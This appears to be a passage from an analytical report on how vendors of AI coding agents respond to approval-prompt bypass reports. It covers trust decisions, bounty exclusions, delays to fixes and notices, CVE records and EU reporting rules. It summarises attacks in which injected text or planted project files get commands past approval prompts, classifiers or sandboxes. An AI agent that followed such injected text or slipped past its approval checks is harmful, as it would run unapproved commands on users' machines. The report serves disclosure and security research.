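The permission has limits, however. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves changes to certain protected files, except in the mode that bypasses approval prompts and in some planning sessions where that mode is available. If Claude Code silently changed one of those files in auto-accept mode, the control would have failed, whatever ran the file afterwards. According to VS Code's documentation, approving an edit and accepting its result are separate decisions. The user normally gets a second chance to review the changes before adding them to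 the project, but that review comes too late if another program has already run the file.

Vendors have almost no argument for dismissing a bypass that acts before the trust question, because the user hasn't yet granted anything. Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2025-59536, which Miggo reproduces, concerns code that ran before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic accepted the report even though the victim had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, since the folder was untrusted because the user hadn't answered yet. Cursor is the exception among the vendors. It closed Manifold's report, and that is the hardest of the refusals to defend.

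Once the user has trusted the folder, the vendor usually has a good case that a bypass is not a vulnerability. Starting a tool server after the user accepted a question naming it is a feature, even if the server turns out to be malicious. AWS has gone further than this test requires by issuing CVEs for flaws that it says could be exploited only in a trusted project.

A tool still has to respect the limits of the trust a user gives it. *Terminal auto replies restriction* (meganrogge, 2026), a Microsoft advisory published on 10 February 2026, describes a VS Code flaw in which commands that ran automatically in a trusted folder could keep running when the user opened other folders in the same window. Microsoft rated the flaw high. The user had trusted one folder, and VS Code in effect extended that trust to the others.

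Later changes to the same folder are the one case the distinction doesn't settle. Anthropic and Google say the original decision covers them, while Immersive Labs, like Mindgard before it, objects that the user judged only what the folder contained at the time. Immersive Labs suggests recording a fingerprint of each file that can start programs, and asking the user again when one of those files changes. Some people would click through the new question, as Immersive Labs admits, but it would tell them what had changed since their original decision.

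### Secondary defences in other software

Vendors can also argue that an approval prompt is only a secondary defence, and bounty programmes often refuse to pay for weaknesses in secondary defences. The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 exclude reports of browser cookies that lack security flags. These flags mainly limit what an attacker can steal after finding another flaw. The rules also exclude encryption settings that fall short of best practice, unless the researcher demonstrates a working attack.

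Approval bypasses differ from these examples because they depend on the model's tendency to follow injected text, which the vendor can reduce but not remove. A missing cookie flag does no harm until someone finds another flaw, and the vendor can fix that flaw. Researchers who report approval bypasses also usually demonstrate the whole attack, as Anthropic asks in its rule on encryption settings.

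Whether the approval prompt is a secondary defense depends on what else would stop the command. OpenAI can fairly claim that Codex's default sandbox is the primary defense on macOS and Linux. Microsoft's case for Copilot in VS Code is weaker, because it advises users to turn on sandboxing themselves where it is available, and the sandbox allows outbound network access by default. If a user does so and changes nothing else, the approval prompt may still be the main thing that stops a command from sending files to an attacker.

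Ordinary software also shows that a vendor can acknowledge a flaw without paying for it. Askar reported a flaw in VS Code that he explains in terms of workspace trust. Microsoft fixed it, rated it moderate and ruled it ineligible for a bounty. A vendor that thinks an approval prompt is secondary could make the same three separate decisions about a bypass. GitHub and Cursor instead dismissed reports of flaws that they fixed anyway.

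A better argument for leniency is that approval prompts don't stop much. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 143 (13.6%) rejected a clearly dangerous command, and the rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If real users behaved like the testers, an attacker whose command reached the prompt would already succeed 86.4% of the time, and a bypass would raise that only to 100%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. The figures support giving some bypasses a lower priority, but they don't show that a missing prompt is intended behaviour, and attentive users lose the most because they are more likely to have rejected the command.

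The same study suggests that bypasses of auto mode deserve more concern. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, so about 11% would have got through. A flaw that let commands skip the classifier would let all of them through, roughly nine times as many.

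## Delays before fixes and public notices, and fixes without notice

Vendors sometimes fix a bypass after refusing to call it a vulnerability, so users get the fix without an explanation. Even a vendor that accepts a report may not announce the flaw until months after fixing it. Three dates matter to users: when the vendor releases the fix, when it announces the flaw, and when a CVE record that scanning software can read is published.

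### The dated cases

The table lists 17 reports with known dates, from the fastest fix to the slowest. Two rows come from *GhostApproval*, Wiz's account of the flaw it reported to six vendors. Figures are in days unless marked otherwise. "None found" means no notice or record is known, and "unknown" means a date needed for the calculation is missing.

| Product and finder | Report to fix | Fix to vendor notice | Fix to CVE record |
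|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Aim Labs, 2025 | 1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cursor CLI, Manifold, 2026 | 3 | None found | None found |
| Copilot CLI, PromptArmor, 2026 | 12 | None found, apart from a line in the release notes | None found |
| Codex CLI, Check Point, 2025 | 13 | None found | 237 |
| Amazon Q, Rehberger, 2025 | 13 | 82 | None found |
| Kiro, Rehberger, 2025 | 17 | 67 | None found |
| Amazon Q tool servers, Wiz, 2026 | 22 | 42 | 42 |
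| Gemini CLI, Tracebit, 2025 | 28 | None found | None found |
| Claude Code, CodeAnt AI, 2026 | 32 | In preparation on day 3 | In preparation on day 3 |
| Cursor sandbox, Cato, 2026 | 42 | Unknown | 84 |
| Copilot, Rehberger, 2025 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity file search, Lisichkin, 2026 | 52 or 53 | None found | None found |
| Amazon Q, GhostApproval, 2026 | 83 | 27 | 27 |
| Antigravity, GhostApproval, 2026 | 85 | None found by day 47 | None by day 47 |
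| Cursor allowlist, Lisichkin, 2025 | About 5 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cursor on Windows, Mindgard, 2025 | At least 210 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Codex sandbox, Zero Day Initiative, 2026 | No fix by day 63 | – | – |

"Fix" means the release of a version users could install, where that date is known. The one-day figure for Aim Labs comes from CyberScoop. It may refer to the day Cursor changed its code, because Cursor announced a different repair in October 2025 before releasing it. The 210 days for Mindgard's flaw end on 13 July 2026. *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, written by a customer, mentions press reports that Cursor had "addressed" the flaw by then. The complete fix probably came later.

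Sources also disagree about when Cursor fixed one of the two flaws Cato found. Wiz found the same flaw independently and reported it on 27 February. Ravia says that Cursor fixed it in version 3.0, released on 2 April, and that it got its CVE number on 5 June. Wiz gives 5 June as the date of the fix but also lists 3.0 as the fixed version, so it probably mistook the date of the CVE number for the date of the fix. The fix took 34 days by Ravia's date and 98 by Wiz's.

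The table omits two other delays because the report dates are unknown. AWS fixed a data leak in Amazon Q on 29 July 2025 and announced it 70 days later. Google's CVE record for the April 2026 Gemini CLI flaw appeared 61 days after the company's advisory.

### What the figures can show

Vendors released a fix within the customary 90 days in 14 of the 17 cases, and nine of the fixes took 32 days or less. Only eight would have met the 30-day limit that Project Zero will apply from January 2028.

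Researchers chose to publish these cases, so they are not a random sample. A dispute gives a researcher a reason to write an article, while a bug that the vendor fixed and paid for without argument may never become public. The sample also leaves out researchers who accepted a rejection and published nothing. The table shows how long some delays lasted, but not how common such delays are or which vendor is fastest. AWS alone took from 13 to 83 days.

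A short total can also hide a bad first decision. Cursor's 42 days on Cato's reports include the week in which it rejected and then reopened them. Google kept the flaw in Tracebit's report at the lowest severity rating for 26 of its 28 days. GitHub closed PromptArmor's report after one day and changed the software eleven days later. Cursor took three days to partly fix the flaw Manifold reported, and then dismissed the report.

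Vendors' fix times can be compared more fairly for GhostApproval, because Wiz reported the same flaw to all six vendors between 12 February and 5 March 2026. Google and AWS took almost the same time to fix it. Cursor was much faster, but it had received a report of the flaw from Cato eight days before Wiz's. The makers of Augment and Windsurf had not told Wiz of any fix by the time it published on 8 July, more than four months after its reports.

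Anthropic's interval is impossible to calculate. It closed the report as informative, then told Wiz in July that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and in May Adversa AI still found a prompt that didn't show the link's destination, so the February warning may have covered only some cases. A public notice describing the change would have let Wiz check this before spending time on a report, and given Anthropic credit for any work it had already done.

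The gaps between fix and notice are easier to interpret because the vendor controls both dates. AWS published its notices 67 to 82 days after the fixes in 2025 and 27 to 42 days after them in 2026. It announced both 2026 Amazon Q flaws in one bulletin after fixing the second, possibly so that customers had to update only once. Microsoft released the fix and the CVE for Rehberger's Copilot flaw together in its monthly update, although waiting for that update may have lengthened the 44 days before the fix.

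### Whom a silent fix harms

Developers whose tools update themselves lose little from a silent fix, as long as the update arrives. AWS told Wiz that reloading the editor triggers the Amazon Q update, so someone who leaves the editor open for weeks may still be running the old version, as may anyone whose company network blocks automatic updates. Anthropic includes its standard advice to people who update by hand even in its notice for a Claude Code sandbox flaw with a score of 10.0, listed in Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-39861*.

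Companies that pin a tool to a tested version have to weigh the risk that an update will break something against the risk of keeping the old version. A fix without notice hides the second risk from them. GitHub's release notes also hid it by leaving out the danger of the flaw PromptArmor reported.

A missing CVE affects how companies prioritize repairs, as well as the scanners that look for old versions. Companies use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a CVE within 30 days. GCVE lists an October 2026 estimate of 6.6% for Check Point's Codex flaw, higher than for about 94% of CVEs. Shodan lists 0.1% for the Claude Code flaw with the 10.0 score. A flaw without a CVE gets no estimate, so companies that sort their repairs by EPSS will miss it.

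A poor vulnerability record can be nearly as unhelpful as none. In the CVE Program entry for Mindgard's flaw, VulnCheck listed version 3.2.16 as affected but also marked all unlisted versions as affected by default. A scanner that uses the default would flag even a repaired copy of Cursor, while one that uses the separate product identifier would flag only 3.2.16. VulnCheck last updated the entry on 28 July, before Cursor named a fixed version in August. Cursor knows which versions had the flaw, so it could have supplied the correct range from the start.

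Staying silent can also hurt the vendor, as when a customer's security team paused its use of Cursor after Mindgard's article. The customer asked on Cursor's forum for a permanent place where the company would announce such fixes. Later in the thread, a Cursor employee confirmed the code change, called the criticism "fair feedback" and said Cursor would work on how it communicates such issues, but didn't say where it would announce them.

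Cursor already had a channel for publishing security advisories, so the lack of one does not explain its silence about the flaw Mindgard reported. The Hacker News (2026) counted 33 advisories from the company by 15 July and found none about that flaw. Cursor published one of them on 13 February, three days before Mindgard asked for an update on its report and got no answer. It published two more on the day Mindgard disclosed the flaw publicly.

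Products built on another vendor's code can also inherit its flaws, as Antigravity did from Windsurf. In its June 2026 bulletin, AWS told customers to patch any "forked or derivative code", meaning software built from its own. Anyone who maintains such a version has to find the relevant change and copy it across. If the original vendor describes the repair as routine maintenance, the maintainer may reasonably leave it for later.

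Public notice of a flaw can help users before a fix exists if they can protect themselves, as with Mindgard's advice on blocking programs in project folders. But AWS wrote that no workarounds were available for the two Amazon Q flaws of 2026, so announcing those flaws early would have helped attackers more than customers.

### Whom silence may protect

The best argument for delaying public notice of a fix is that the delay may protect people who have not updated yet, as long as attackers don't spot the change. If most copies update themselves within a few weeks, a vendor that waits that long to publish the details exposes fewer people.

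Attackers can find an unannounced fix by comparing the old release with the new one, as Rehberger did with Amazon Q. He already knew where the flaw was, so an attacker without that knowledge would have had more work. But Gemini CLI and Copilot Chat are open source, which makes each change easy to read, and language models make the comparison easier. Withholding notice therefore probably protects users for days or weeks, which can't justify the 237 days between the Codex fix and its CVE record.

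Even this argument no longer applies once a researcher has published. Rehberger described the Amazon Q flaw in August 2025, and AWS issued its notice on 7 October. For more than five weeks, attackers could read how the flaw worked while AWS's customers had no bulletin listing the safe versions. In Check Point's article on Codex, Mill and Vanunu did tell readers to install version 0.23.0 or later, but a vulnerability scanner can't use that advice.

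### The vendors' reasons

In the replies that researchers have quoted, vendors mostly defend a missing notice by arguing that there was nothing to announce, and none says that a notice would help attackers. AWS said an attack required a compromised system, Cursor said it required opening an attacker's project, and GitHub said there was no significant risk, but all three changed their products anyway.

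Vendors gave similar reasons for closing reports from the security company Cymulate. In June 2026, Cymulate described how several agents on Windows could run a program planted in a project, much as Cursor's editor did in Mindgard's case. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI closed the Codex report as "Not Applicable" because an attacker who could replace the program would already have access to the system. In the attack Cymulate described, however, the program arrives inside a downloaded project. Cursor closed the report on its command-line agent after eight days, saying that such findings "lack an attack vector".

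Google accepted Cymulate's report of a flaw in Gemini CLI as valid. GitHub paid a bounty for the flaw Cymulate reported in Copilot CLI, then reduced its rating to low. Neither company had released a fix by 4 June, so users of all four tools were in roughly the same position, whatever the vendor had decided about the report.

Anthropic gave a different reason in the GhostApproval case. It described its February change as proactive hardening after an internal review, and vendors don't usually publish advisories for hardening. Omitting an advisory is reasonable when a change only adds a precaution, but less so when the old prompt could hide from users which file they were changing, because people on older versions still face that risk regardless of who found the flaw. OpenAI's CVE policy has the same gap, since OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for flaws that outsiders report.

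Automatic updates are not a good reason either, since AWS and Anthropic have both published notices that reassure most customers and warn the rest.

### When a CVE record is due

The CVE Program's rules put pressure on a vendor mainly after a flaw becomes public. A CVE record is due within 24 to 72 hours of disclosure, according to BriefGlance's *DTEX Gains CVE Authority, Raising Bar for Security Transparency* (2026). A vendor that fixes a flaw without disclosing it may therefore never face this deadline.

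Even when a flaw is already public, its record can appear well after that deadline. MITRE published the Codex record 134 days after Check Point's article. GCVE gives MITRE a grade of E, or 28 out of 100, for its records over the previous 180 days.

A CVE can also appear quickly without the vendor's help. VulnCheck's record for Mindgard's flaw appeared three days after the article. But someone has to request a CVE, and none is known for Manifold's flaw, which has been public since 10 August.

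A CVE number that outsiders obtain may later be rejected. Vulners lists CVE-2026-35022, a Claude Code entry that its numbering body rejected. The body decided that the behaviour was intended because Claude Code's help text warns users to run the non-interactive mode only in trusted folders. A related entry remains public, but NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* marks it "Disputed". A disputed entry is more useful to administrators than a rejected one because they can read the original claim and decide whether it applies to them.

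The CVE Program is planning a separate role for AI companies that find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* still requires participants to follow the ordinary rules, so it does not give them more time.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their products. The Act defines a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

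When a vulnerability is exploited, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. All three go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

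No flaw in the table is known to meet the first definition. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count, because the researcher is not a malicious actor and normally attacks a test machine. CISA recorded only a public proof of concept for both the Codex flaw and Mindgard's. Under the duties now in force, a vendor could fix either flaw without notice unless it learned of a real attack.

The second kind of event could include tampering like that done to Amazon Q's plugin in July 2025. The added code never ran, but the Act treats an incident as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. AWS would probably have to report a similar incident today, but the reporting duty would not cover the working approval bypass that AWS also fixed in July 2025.

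Under the Act as adopted, a broader obligation applies from 11 December 2027. Once a security update is available, manufacturers must publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes, including the affected product, the severity and what users should do. They may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update, but only in justified cases where the risk of publishing outweighs the benefit.

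That rule directly addresses silent fixes. It leaves room for a delay of a few weeks, like AWS's in 2026, but would make it much harder for a vendor to defend never disclosing a fix. The Act also defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for flaws outside a bounty's scope. A vendor could still argue that an approval bypass is intended behaviour, but it would have to explain why it changed the product.
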